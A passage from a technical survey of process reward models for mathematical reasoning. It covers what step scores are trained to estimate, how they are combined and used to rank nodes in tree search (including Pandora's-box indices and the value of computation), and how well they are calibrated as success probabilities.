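The two targets that can only fall are closely related. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) treats a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it, so a step is correct exactly when it has a correct continuation. This equivalence rests on the axiom that a solution with any incorrect step ends in a wrong answer, which real solutions violate. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues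 (2025) checked by hand solutions with correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy. They found reasoning errors in a substantial share of them, and in a larger share on harder problems.

They also compared the targets directly by training 7-billion-parameter PRMs on different labels. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution, the PRM trained on 264,000 human-annotated examples had an average F1 score of 56.5, and one trained on 860,000 rollout-labelled examples had 40.1. (F1 here combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions.) When each PRM picked the best of eight complete solutions, the rollout-trained one did slightly better, with 65.9% correct against 64.9%. A one-point difference is small, but this reversal is what one would expect if the two PRMs had learned different things, since rollout labels can give a flawed step a high score when the policy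 tends to recover from it, even though human annotators would mark it as wrong.

In the training data for the released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models, each step has a hard label based on eight rollouts. An example is kept only if a 72-billion-parameter language model, judging the steps directly, agrees with the rollout labels on where the error is. This moves the training target from success probability towards step correctness. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench.

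Several newer models also target correctness. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines its target by the position of the first error, and notes that other work uses "PRM" for models that behave like value functions. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains models to write "correct" or "incorrect" for every step and then a verdict on the answer. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), GenPRM writes out its reasons and then a correctness label.

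The labelling scheme of *VersaPRM* (2025) allows a "good" step to repair an earlier mistake, or even to head in the wrong direction if the approach is logical. A score trained on these labels therefore doesn't always estimate whether the solution is correct so far. It can rise again after an error and has no fixed direction of drift.

What a step score was trained to estimate matters when a search uses the score for something else. *CMCTS* (2025) uses the probability that a PRM assigns to the label "positive" directly as Q, which in MCTS should be the average result of a step. If "positive" means that the step is correct, a correct step that doesn't lead to a solution still gets a high Q.

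### Products, minima and sums

Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and calculate it as the product of the step scores. Each step score is at most 1, so adding a step never raises the product. A solution with two steps at 0.80 gets 0.64, and one with ten steps at 0.95 gets 0.60. The shorter solution scores higher, although each of its steps is four times as likely to be wrong.

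If both solutions are finished, this order is defensible because the shorter one is more likely to be free of errors. On a search frontier, though, the two-step node may still need many more steps. If it needs eight more at 0.95 each, its chance of finishing without an error is 0.64 × 0.66, or about 0.42, compared with 0.60 for the completed ten-step solution.

Adding the logarithms of the step scores gives the same ranking as multiplying the scores. In this example, the sums are −0.45 and −0.51. Ranking nodes by the total log-probability of their text has the same bias, because each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged.

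The minimum falls more slowly. In this example it is higher for the longer solution, at 0.95 versus 0.80. But a longer solution has more chances to get a low score. If step scores were random numbers spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the expected minimum would be 0.87 for two steps and 0.82 for ten.

Choosing between the product and the minimum of the step scores seems to matter little for complete solutions. When Lightman and colleagues picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, the product got 78.2% right and the minimum 77.6%, a difference of three problems. They mention that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. Best-first search probably compares partial solutions that differ more in length, because its frontier can hold nodes at depths 1 and 10 at the same time.

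Multiplying success probabilities makes less sense, because each one already accounts for the earlier steps. Branch B in the table ends in a solution that is certainly right, but its product is 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 1, or 0.24. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues made this argument and tested it by choosing among eight complete solutions. The last score worked much better than the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the opposite was true for PRMs trained on human or language-model judgments.

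They also found that in four open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. They took this as a sign that these models had shifted from judging the process to judging the answer. A simpler explanation for PRMs trained on rollouts is that an exact success probability is 0, its minimum, at the last step of every failed solution.

*PRISM* (2026) scores a solution's steps by the share that a verifier marks correct, counting neutral steps as half, so the step score doesn't shrink just because the solution is longer. It then combines this share with a verdict on the final answer so that steps marked correct can't outweigh a wrong answer.

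### Progress towards the answer

Some scores rise with depth by design. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, wanted a value that reflects both whether the steps are correct and how much they contribute. The value starts at 0 for the bare problem, and each step updates it:

$$v_k = \max\left(v_{k-1} + \frac{1 - v_{k-1}}{m_k + 1}\,(1 - 2r_k),\; 0\right)$$

Here m_k is the smallest number of further steps needed to reach the correct answer, and r_k is 0 for a correct step and 1 for a wrong one. In the training data, a step counts as correct if the search tree contains a correct answer below it. The model learns to predict v directly.

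For a flawless solution of K steps, the formula gives k/K after step k. Branch B takes five steps, so its values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Branch A takes two, so its first step gets 0.5. Unlike step correctness, a score like this can distinguish a nearly finished solution from one that has only its first step.

The drawback appears after a late mistake. Suppose the policy takes four correct steps along branch B and then makes an error from which the search could not recover. For a wrong step, the training procedure leaves m at its previous value, here 1, so B's value falls by 0.2/2, from 0.8 to 0.7. A best-first search with these exact values would extend B, now a dead end, before A, which has a value of 0.5 but is one step from the answer.

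### Advantage

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the reward for a step should be the change it makes in the success probability. In reinforcement learning this is the step's *advantage*:

$$A(s,a) = V(s + a) - V(s)$$

In their example, a beam search has two nodes. A candidate step from one node lowers the probability of success by 0.05, and a step from the other raises it by 0.20. Ranking by success probability keeps the first step, because it started from a better node, and drops the second. They would rather reward the step that made progress, so that the search explores more.

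Since success probability has no drift, the advantages of the policy's own next steps average to zero at every node. An advantage also doesn't indicate the success probability reached. A step from 0.05 to 0.25 and a step from 0.70 to 0.90 both get +0.20, so a best-first search that ranked nodes by the latest advantage would rank the two resulting nodes equally.

The sum of advantages does recover the level. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) writes the outcome of a solution as the starting success probability plus all the later increments. For branch B, the increments add up to 0.55, which takes the success probability from 0.45 at the root to 1. All nodes for one problem share a root, so ranking them by summed exact advantages gives the same order as ranking them by success probability. When the advantages are estimated, their errors add up too. If the errors are independent and equally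 large, a sum over nine steps has three times the standard error of a single step.

Setlur and colleagues measure the advantage of each step under a separate model, the prover, rather than under the policy that writes the steps. A very strong prover can succeed from almost anywhere and a very weak one fails from almost anywhere, so in both cases a step hardly changes the prover's success rate and the advantages are close to zero. Because the prover is not the policy, its advantages need not average zero over the policy's steps.

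The search ranks steps by the policy's success probability plus a multiple of the prover's advantage. This score drifts with depth. In the simplest case, the prover is the policy and the multiple is 1. A node with a success probability of 0.50, reached by a step that raised it by 0.20, then scores 0.70, but its children's scores will average 0.50. In beam search, a drift shared by all nodes at one depth would not change their ranking, but this drift is larger, by design, for nodes that have just made a big gain.

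With policies of 2 to 27 billion parameters, beam search with the combined score was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. This comparison changes both the search method and the score. Setlur and colleagues also report that adding advantages worked better than the usual practice of ranking by success probability.

### Preferences among siblings

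*Process preference model* is the name that *rStar-Math* (2025) gives to a scorer trained only on comparisons. The motive is that rollout estimates are too noisy to serve as exact targets but can still separate the best steps from the worst. At each step, the training procedure picks the two candidates with the highest estimates and the two with the lowest, where the good ones must lead to a correct answer and the bad ones to a wrong answer. Except at the final step, both members of a pair continue the same partial solution. The loss for a good step a⁺ and a bad step a⁻ from node s is

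$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(s + a^{+}) - r(s + a^{-})\bigr)$$

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Now add a constant c(s) to the score of every child of s:

$$\bigl[r(s + a^{+}) + c(s)\bigr] - \bigl[r(s + a^{-}) + c(s)\bigr] = r(s + a^{+}) - r(s + a^{-})$$

The constant cancels, so the loss doesn't change, and every parent can have a constant of its own.

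Suppose one parent's two children score 0.6 and 0.2, and another parent's score −0.1 and −0.5. Each pair has a gap of 0.4 and a loss of 0.51. Adding 0.8 to both scores in the second pair gives 0.7 and 0.3 with the same loss, but the highest-scoring node on the frontier is now a child of the second parent. Since many different sets of scores fit the sibling comparisons in the training data equally well, it makes no sense to ask whether an exact score of this kind drifts.

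Two details of the system limit this freedom. First, final steps rarely have siblings with different answers, so at that depth the procedure compares whole solutions, which may have different parents. This ties the scores of finished solutions to each other. Second, the network ends in a function that keeps every score between −1 and 1, which bounds the constants but doesn't determine them. In practice, the constants won't be arbitrary, because one network scores all nodes. They will depend on how that network generalises, which may or may not follow success probability.

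The rStar-Math search then uses these scores as the starting values in MCTS. A node's total starts at its preference score, each visit adds the result at the end of that descent, and the search divides the total by the number of visits. A constant c added to every preference score therefore adds c/N to a node's value after N visits. This effect fades as the search continues, but it doesn't cancel between siblings with different visit counts. With c = 0.4, a sibling with one visit gains 0.4 and a sibling with four visits gains 0.1, so a positive constant acts as an extra exploration bonus.

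The search was still useful. On MATH problems, the final 7-billion-parameter policy got 78.4% right with a single solution and 89.4% when the search produced eight solutions and the preference model chose among them.

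## If every score were a correct probability, should search extend the highest one?

Even if every step score were the exact success probability of its node, best-first search would sometimes extend the wrong node. It could compare any two nodes on the frontier, whatever their depths, but each score would only be the probability that the policy succeeds when it finishes a solution once, without any search. A search samples several next steps, drops the poor ones and returns to other branches, and two nodes with the same success probability can benefit from this to very different degrees.

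### Equal probability, unequal spread

Suppose two nodes both have a success probability of 0.5. From the *forked* node, half of the policy's next steps lead to a node at 0.9 and half to a node at 0.1. From the *flat* node, every next step leads to another node at 0.5. If the policy writes one next step, the new node's success probability averages 0.5 in both cases, because exact success probabilities have no drift.

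Now let the policy write four next steps, and let the search keep the best. At least one of the four steps from the forked node is good with probability 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 15/16, so the expected success probability of the node it keeps is

$$\tfrac{15}{16}\times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{16}\times 0.1 = 0.85$$

From the flat node it is still 0.5.

Plain sampling takes an average over next steps, while search takes a maximum over the K steps it has sampled:

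$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s+a)\bigr], \qquad V_K(s) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{i\le K} V(s+a_i)\Bigr]$$

Value models learn to predict V. V_K is the chance of success if the search picks the best of K next steps and the policy then finishes the solution normally. It depends on K and on whether the search can identify the best candidate. If the scores didn't distinguish a node at 0.9 from one at 0.1, the forked node would be worth 0.5 again.

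The flat node may only need more steps. Along a solution, the squared changes in an exact score add up to p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.25 for both nodes. The forked node's next step contributes 0.16 of this and the flat node's contributes none, so the flat node's score changes only in later steps. If its children are all forked nodes, the search can write one step, then four candidates for the next, and also reach 0.85, using five steps instead of four.

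Spread helps only if the search selects among partial solutions. If the policy instead writes four separate completions from either node and a checker tests them all, at least one succeeds 94% of the time.

### Equal probability, unequal cost

Now take a *far* node, eight steps from an answer, and a *near* node, one step from an answer, again both at 0.5. If every step takes the same compute, one completion from the far node takes as much as eight from the near node. With a checker to test the answers, the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, compared with 50% for the single completion. Best-first search treats the two nodes as tied. The near node would be the better choice even if its success probability were only 0.10, because eight completions would then have a 57% chance of at least one success.

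The argument is weaker without a checker. Eight completions from the near node give about four right answers and four wrong ones, and the search has to choose between them. A majority vote will usually work if the wrong answers differ, but not if the policy keeps making the same mistake.

### Pandora's box

Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) shows how to combine value, spread and cost into one priority for a class of economic problems. In Weitzman's problem, Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with a fee for opening it and an unknown reward drawn independently from a distribution she knows. She opens boxes one at a time, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the largest reward she has found.

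Weitzman gives each box an index, the *reservation price* z. This is the size of a guaranteed reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between keeping it and opening the box. If there are no delays or interest, z solves

$$c = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(x - z,\, 0)\bigr]$$

where c is the fee and x the unknown reward. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box would beat the guaranteed reward. The optimal strategy is to open the box with the highest index, then the next highest, and to stop once the best reward so far exceeds the index of every closed box.

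Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, work through a version of Weitzman's own example. Box A costs 15 and contains 55 or 100 with equal probability. Box B costs 20 and contains 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Box B beats a guaranteed reward z only if it contains 240, so its index solves

$$0.2\,(240 - z) = 20$$

which gives z = 140. The same calculation gives 70 for box A. Pandora should therefore open B first, although on its own A is worth 62.5 after the fee and B only 28. Starting with B earns 78 on average and starting with A earns 75. Finding 240 in B ends the search at once, whereas after opening A she would go on to open B whatever she found.

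To apply this to the forked and flat nodes, we can treat each candidate next step as a box whose reward is the success probability of the resulting node, with each step costing 0.05 in the same units. The forked node's index z satisfies 0.5(0.9 − z) = 0.05, so z = 0.80, while the flat node's index is 0.45.

Only rewards above the index affect it. If the forked node's bad steps led to 0.7 instead of 0.1, its success probability would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, but its index would stay at 0.80. Weitzman concludes that options with unlikely but large rewards deserve early investigation, even if they are less likely to supply the reward Pandora finally keeps.

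When every box contains either the same prize R or nothing, the index is R − c/p, where p is the chance of the prize and c is the cost of opening the box. Pandora then opens the boxes in descending order of p/c, the probability of success per unit of cost. Completions that a checker can test fit this case. The probability of success per step is 0.5 for the near node and 0.0625 for the far node.

### Where a reasoning tree breaks the rule

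Weitzman's rule assumes no limit on total spending, but most searches have a fixed budget. Weitzman notes that if Pandora could open only one box, she should choose A. Under a fixed budget, the node with the higher ratio p/c can also be the worse choice. A near node with a success probability of 0.07 has a ratio of 0.07, higher than the far node's 0.0625. But if exactly eight steps remain, eight completions from the near node have only a 44% chance of at least one success, while one completion from the far node has a 50% chance. Tuisov (2026) makes the general point in *Search as Computation Allocation* that dividing value by the computation required is a heuristic, and that a hard budget requires comparing what the search could still achieve after each choice.

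A search also can't open a node before its parent. Beyhaghi and Cai report that an optimal index still exists when boxes form a tree and each becomes available only after its parent, with a formula that accounts for this order.

The distributions are harder to know. The forked node's index depends on its next steps leading to 0.9 or 0.1, but a success probability gives only their average. To learn the rest, the search has to sample next steps, and the index was supposed to show whether that was worth the compute. Cinquin and colleagues used this kind of index to decide when to stop sampling next steps, and they estimated the distribution from the PRM scores seen so far.

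The boxes in a reasoning tree are not independent, because a node's success probability is the average of its children's. Opening one box therefore changes the expected rewards of others. Weitzman thought that the best strategy with dependent rewards could be very complicated, and later work supports this. Beyhaghi and Cai cite a proof for a version in which the searcher looks for the lowest price and learns the distribution from samples. In that version, even roughly approximating the best adaptive strategy takes exponentially many samples.

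### The value of a computation

Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a more general approach that treats each possible computation as an action and asks how much it would improve the final decision. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the decision from performing a computation and continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. By this standard, a high score alone is not a reason to extend a node. For example, extending a node at 0.99 has no value if the search already has an answer that passed the checker.

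The exact value of a computation assumes that the search continues optimally afterward, and Tuisov observes that calculating it is generally as hard as solving the original search problem. The usual shortcut is the *myopic* value, which assumes the search stops after this one computation. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, show that a search using the myopic value tends to stop too early, because changing the decision often takes more than one computation. For example, the next step from a flat node with forked children improves nothing, so its myopic value is zero before any deduction for compute, although five steps would reach 0.85. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) reports that the myopic value of a single sample is frequently zero.

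Hay and colleagues also give a small example in which no index can work. There are three options:

- Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, with equal probability.
- Option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability.
- Option 3 has a known value.

Examining option 1 or option 2 reduces the payoff by 0.2, and the value of option 3 is already known. If that value is very low, examining option 1 first is best, with an average net payoff of 1.05, against 1.01 for starting with option 2. If it is 1, starting with option 2 is better, with an average of 1.20 against 1.14. The best order therefore depends on option 3. An index for either of the other options would be calculated from that option alone, so ranking by index cannot give the best order in both cases.

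This doesn't contradict Weitzman, because Pandora must open a box before she can keep its contents, whereas an option here can be chosen without being examined. A reasoning search without a checker can likewise let the policy finish from a promising node and return the answer without scoring it. The gain from examining one node first may therefore depend on the other nodes on the frontier.

The same paper criticises the exploration bonus in MCTS. The bonus comes from *bandit* problems, where every trial yields a real reward, so trying a poor option loses reward. In a search, a simulation usually takes the same computation whether the simulated move is good or bad. Hay and colleagues argue that bandit rules are therefore too reluctant to examine options that currently look poor. In a program for 9×9 Go, they tested an alternative that chose simulations at the root by an upper bound on their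 value and left the rest of the tree to ordinary MCTS. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of games against the unmodified program. Some of that gain came from stopping early on easy moves and saving the simulations for later ones. They had no better rule for nodes below the root, where a reasoning search spends most of its computation.

### Fewer candidates where siblings agree

Tuisov proves that uncertainty, though easier to measure than the value of computation, can be an arbitrarily bad substitute for it. In his construction, one computation reveals the result of a fair coin toss that barely affects the decision. Another reveals something less uncertain, but a mistake about it would cause a large loss. Choosing by information gained favours the coin toss. However, if the possible loss is bounded and depends only on the quantity in question, a computation that reveals very little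 about that quantity can't have a large myopic value.

*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* relies on the safer direction by cutting the budget where siblings are so alike that uncertainty appears low. The method grew out of a pilot study on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 20 continuations per node. Most continuations from the same node had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. More similar continuations also led to fewer distinct answers, with a mean correlation close to −0.5. Similar siblings tended to have similar continuations, so a search can set the budget before generating those continuations.

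Two solutions to the same problem will resemble each other even if one has a wrong sign, so the 0.95 figure is less striking than it looks. The paper acknowledges that its theory may not cover steps that differ in a single digit or sign but lead to different answers. It also assumes that low diversity persists from a node to its children. A low-diversity node with high-diversity children would violate this assumption, and the method would cut the budget just before branching became useful.

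In the main experiments, the policy normally generates four candidates per node. The search measures how much they differ and rescales the result to a range of 0 to 1 across the nodes it is comparing. If a node scores below 0.5 on this scale, the search keeps only its two highest-scoring candidates and later gives each of them two children instead of four. Because the scale is relative, the least diverse node always falls below the threshold, even when candidates are diverse overall.

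With the 8-billion-parameter model, the method saved between 10% and 64% of tokens on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME24, a set of harder competition problems. With MCTS, accuracy rose in two of six settings, fell in two and stayed the same in two. With beam search, accuracy fell in five of six settings, by at most 2.2 percentage points, so saving tokens may have slightly reduced accuracy there. The largest saving, 90%, came from MCTS with a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, where the average token count fell from about 134,000 to 14,000.

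It is less clear how much of this is due to measuring diversity. On GSM8K, raising the threshold cut the budget at more nodes and saved more tokens, while accuracy stayed roughly level. This suggests that many of the extra candidates were unnecessary even at fairly diverse nodes. Another test replaced text diversity with the variance of the siblings' PRM scores, which is closer to the spread that distinguishes the forked node from the flat one. In PRM-guided beam search with the 8-billion-parameter model, score variance did no better than text diversity, with accuracy of 87.5% against 90.0% on GSM8K and 57% against 58% on MATH-500.

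### What nodes have in common

The 99.6% for the near node assumes that each completion succeeds independently with probability 0.5. Calibration guarantees only that completions from nodes scored 0.5 succeed half the time on average. If half of these nodes contain a fatal mistake and the other half always succeed, the score is still perfectly calibrated, but eight completions from one node all succeed or all fail, so the chance of at least one success is 50%.

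Different nodes can share this kind of uncertainty. Suppose two nodes with scores of 0.6 rely on the same intermediate result, which has a 60% chance of being right and decides whether they both succeed. A third node, with a score of 0.5, uses an unrelated method. Completing the two highest-scoring nodes gives a 60% chance of at least one success. Completing one of them and the third node gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%.

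Even when every score is a correct probability, completions that share a sampled step are correlated. If the policy samples four completions independently from the forked node, at least one succeeds 94% of the time. If it first samples one next step and then completes the solution four times from there, the figure is 67%, because half the time all four completions start from a node with a 0.1 probability of success.

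A good search priority would therefore combine the success probability with the remaining work and the spread among next steps. The lengths of the rollouts behind the training labels already show how much work remained, and grouping those rollouts by first step would show the spread, although eight per node are too few to measure it well. A score computed for each node separately can't include the correlation between nodes, so the search has to estimate it from the steps that the nodes under consideration share or from how their results vary together.

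## How accurate are step scores as probabilities, and can they be recalibrated?

If a search sets budgets or thresholds from step scores, those scores need to be close to the true success probabilities. Park and colleagues found that scores from open PRMs are often much too high. They also trained a correction that removed most of the measured error on hard problems.

They tested six policies with 1 to 8 billion parameters: two general Llama models, two Qwen models specialised in mathematics, and two models that had learned long-form reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Each policy wrote eight solutions per question, then eight rollouts from every step of every solution. They measured a step's success probability as the share of its rollouts that reached the right answer, and compared it with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They used MATH500 and the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME as test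 questions. They trained the correction on 500 other MATH questions, so the AIME results show how well it carries over to harder problems.

| Policy | MATH500: accuracy of one solution | ECE before | ECE after | AIME: accuracy of one solution | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
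| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Nearly all of the error came from overestimation. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME, overestimated nodes accounted for 97% of the mean squared error. Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worst for weak policies and hard problems. The table supports the conclusion about hard problems, but it supports the one about weak policies only on MATH500. On AIME, the weakest policy had the smallest error and the strongest had the largest. Perhaps the PRM can detect the mistakes that a 1-billion-parameter model makes on AIME, while the R1-trained models make more plausible mistakes.

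The correction helped much more on AIME than on MATH500, where the Qwen and R1-trained policies had less error to remove. A variant of ECE weights every bin equally, however many nodes it contains. By that measure, the error for Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell only from 0.389 to 0.283 on AIME and rose from 0.098 to 0.123 on MATH500. Some bins with few nodes must therefore still be poorly calibrated. On AIME, where most nodes fail, these are probably the high-score bins, which hold the nodes that best-first search would extend.

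### Why the scores run high

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits a PRM's error into two parts:

$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

Here r is the score, q₁ is the success probability under the policy that generated the training rollouts, and q₂ is the success probability under the policy used in the search. If the training policy succeeds from a node 80% of the time and the search policy 50% of the time, a PRM that learned its labels perfectly still overestimates the search policy's success probability by 0.30. A PRM whose only input is the problem and the steps can't be right for both policies, because it gives the same text the same score.

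How accurate step scores are as probabilities of success also depends on the training target. Label filtering moved the target of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM towards step correctness, so the model can give a high score to a solution that is correct so far but that a weak policy has little chance of finishing.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) attributes overly high scores to a surplus of correct steps in the training data, made worse by the usual cross-entropy loss. This can't be the whole explanation, because cross-entropy is lowest when predictions match the true frequencies. If 90% of training steps are correct, an average score of 0.9 is right for that data. It becomes an overestimate when the PRM scores harder problems, where more steps are wrong, and their text doesn't clearly distinguish them from the training problems.

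### Predicting percentiles

Park and colleagues replace the PRM's final layer with one that gives three estimates: the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability. The 10th percentile is a cautious figure that the success probability should exceed for nine nodes out of ten. For the percentile β, the loss on one node is

$$\beta\,\max(0,\ \tilde p - \hat r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\ \hat r - \tilde p)$$

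where p̃ is the measured share of successful rollouts and r̂ is the prediction. With β = 0.1, a prediction that is 0.2 too high costs 0.18, while one that is 0.2 too low costs 0.02. The average loss is lowest when 10% of the measured values fall below the prediction. With β = 0.5, errors in both directions cost the same, so the best prediction is the median, which is the figure behind the table. Training averages the loss over the three percentiles and also adjusts a small number of added weights inside the PRM.

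Rollout noise makes the 10th percentile too low. Suppose every node in a group has a success probability of exactly 0.5. Eight rollouts give at most one success 4% of the time and at most two successes 14% of the time, so the 10th percentile of the measured success rate is 2/8. A model that learned this target perfectly would output 0.25, even though no node's success probability is below 0.5.

Li and colleagues avoid this by training on the number of successful rollouts. Their PRM predicts a Beta distribution over the success probability, with a mean μ and a concentration κ that measures how reliable the mean is. The loss depends on how likely the observed count would be if the node's success probability were drawn from that distribution and each rollout then succeeded with that probability. This accounts for the noise in the count, so the Beta distribution only has to express uncertainty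 about the probability itself. At a mean of 0.5, the distribution's standard deviation is 0.25 for κ = 3 and 0.05 for κ = 99.

They used PRMs of 7 to 14 billion parameters to choose among 16 complete solutions to visual reasoning problems, mostly mathematical. Accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher on average than with standard PRMs. The new selection rule also penalised solutions with many uncertain steps, so the gain doesn't come only from better probabilities.

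### Turning a probability into a budget

The main use that Park and colleagues make of the corrected scores is *instance-adaptive scaling*, which gives each problem its own budget. It uses the budget rule from earlier, which for a success probability p and a target chance C of at least one success gives

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. For C = 0.99, this is 7 attempts at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1. The experiments use the 10th percentile as p and allow at most 64 attempts, so every problem with an estimate below about 0.07 gets the full 64. The rollout noise described above is expensive here. At an estimate of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the rule asks for 17 attempts instead of 7.

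In best-of-N, the rule sets the budget before the policy has written anything, so the PRM scores the problem alone. With raw scores, all six policies got the same budget on MATH500, an average of 1.04 attempts per problem, or 1.6% of the maximum of 64. This means the PRM gave nearly every problem a score of at least 0.99. Llama-3.1-8B got 46.7% right with this budget, about the same as with a single attempt. It got 64.4% with all 64 attempts, and 62.2% with corrected scores, which used 36% of the maximum budget.

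On AIME, the corrected scores were so low that five of the six policies used 94% to 100% of the budget and the sixth used 91%. The low scores reflected the difficulty of the problems, but the rule saved little computation.

The formula only estimates the chance that at least one of the N solutions is correct. The search must still choose a correct one, and Park and colleagues kept the original PRM score for that step. Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a PRM better at choosing. They describe ReasonEval-7B, another PRM, as fairly well calibrated before any recalibration, but when it was used to choose among 64 solutions on MATH500, three of the six policies did worse than with a single solution. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 62.8%.

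They also tried adaptive budgets in beam search, where the rule changes either the number of nodes kept or the number of children per node. Because they had limited compute, they applied the search only at every fifth step and ran each experiment once. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, the two versions got 84.6% and 87.4% right with about a third of the fixed budget's compute, versus 82.8% for the fixed budget. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they got 85.4% and 85.6% with a little over half the compute, versus 86.8%. All these runs used the corrected PRM, so they don't show whether its scores rank nodes better than the raw scores do.

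### What one map for all scores can't fix

Recalibration usually means passing every score through the same function. *Temperature scaling* uses

$$g(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function. T is a positive constant chosen to minimise calibration error on validation data. A large T pulls every score towards 0.5, but no score crosses it, so temperature scaling can't correct a 0.6 that should be 0.3. *Isotonic regression* is more flexible and fits whatever non-decreasing step function best matches the data. *Histogram binning* replaces each score with the success rate of its bin.

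Park and colleagues compared all three simple methods with their own correction. The simple methods often helped with a weak policy such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose scores were nearly all too high, but they typically failed on AIME. If a score of 0.9 corresponds to 80% success on MATH and 20% on AIME, no single function of the score can be right for both.

The direction of the error can change with problem difficulty. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a model that judges complete answers. The judge was slightly underconfident over its full training set but overconfident on hard problems, where it gave an average probability of 0.28 and only 17% of the answers were right. A single recalibration map fitted to the full set would raise the scores and make that overconfidence worse. The judge still ranked answers to hard problems well, with an AUROC of 0.89. *AUROC* is the share of all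 pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher score, counting ties as half.

The limitation is stricter for comparisons across depths. In the earlier square-root example, a shallow node scores 0.74 and a better deep node scores 0.70. Temperature scaling keeps the shallow node ahead for every T, and isotonic regression can at best produce a tie. To put the deep node first, the map would have to give 0.70 a higher value than 0.74, which neither method allows. Histogram binning allows it if the higher bin has a lower success rate, but it would then reverse every pair of nodes with those scores, including correctly ordered pairs at the same depth.

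Perfect calibration on pooled data wouldn't help either. Suppose that at every score, half the nodes are shallow and half are deep. The average success probability of nodes with score s is then

$$g(s) = \frac{s^2 + s}{2}$$

because a shallow node's true probability is the square of its score. Passing all scores through this function makes the pooled ECE zero. The shallow node now gets 0.65 and the deep node 0.595, so best-first search still extends the wrong one. The cure is to square the shallow scores and leave the deep ones alone, which requires knowing the depth or something in the text that reveals it.

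*LUCID* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with a language model that rated steps from PRM800K, the data Lightman and colleagues collected. The model rated calculations and late steps too harshly. Shifting all its ratings brought its overall rate closer to the experts' but made it worse at finding unsound steps. After Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the ratings, every step was classified as sound. The method that worked was to show the model its biases, including how they varied with step position, and have it grade the steps again. On 1,000 test steps, this reduced the gap between its overall rate and the experts' by a factor of 8.7 and improved the detection of unsound steps.

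### Corrections that read the node

The fine-tuned PRM of Park and colleagues can avoid the limitation because its input includes the problem and the steps. They mention that it can account for the position of the current step, for example. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) uses the PRM's hidden state, the internal vector the PRM computes for a node.

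The method uses *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving the values as little as possible. In one dimension, the best way to do this is to match percentiles, so learning the map gives every percentile of the success probability at once. The network computes the map as the gradient of a convex function, which guarantees that a higher percentile never gets a lower value, as can happen when percentiles are estimated separately. This guarantee applies only within a node. Nodes with different hidden states get different maps, so the method could correct a wrong ranking of nodes at different depths.

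Having the whole distribution also changes the budget rule. Suppose a problem's success probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and the target is a 90% chance of at least one success. A rule using the average, 0.5, would allow 4 attempts. Ma and colleagues average the chance of success over the distribution, which gives 16 attempts here, because most of the remaining risk of failure comes from the 0.1 case.

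With the Qwen PRM and the same six policies, Ma and colleagues' method reduced ECE by an average of 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME. Their version of quantile regression reduced it by 47% and 25%, but that version is a single linear layer on stored hidden states, whereas Park and colleagues fine-tuned the PRM. The two papers' figures also don't match. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME, the uncorrected ECE is 0.564 in one and 0.355 in the other. Ma and colleagues' MATH500 figures also include nodes from their training data.

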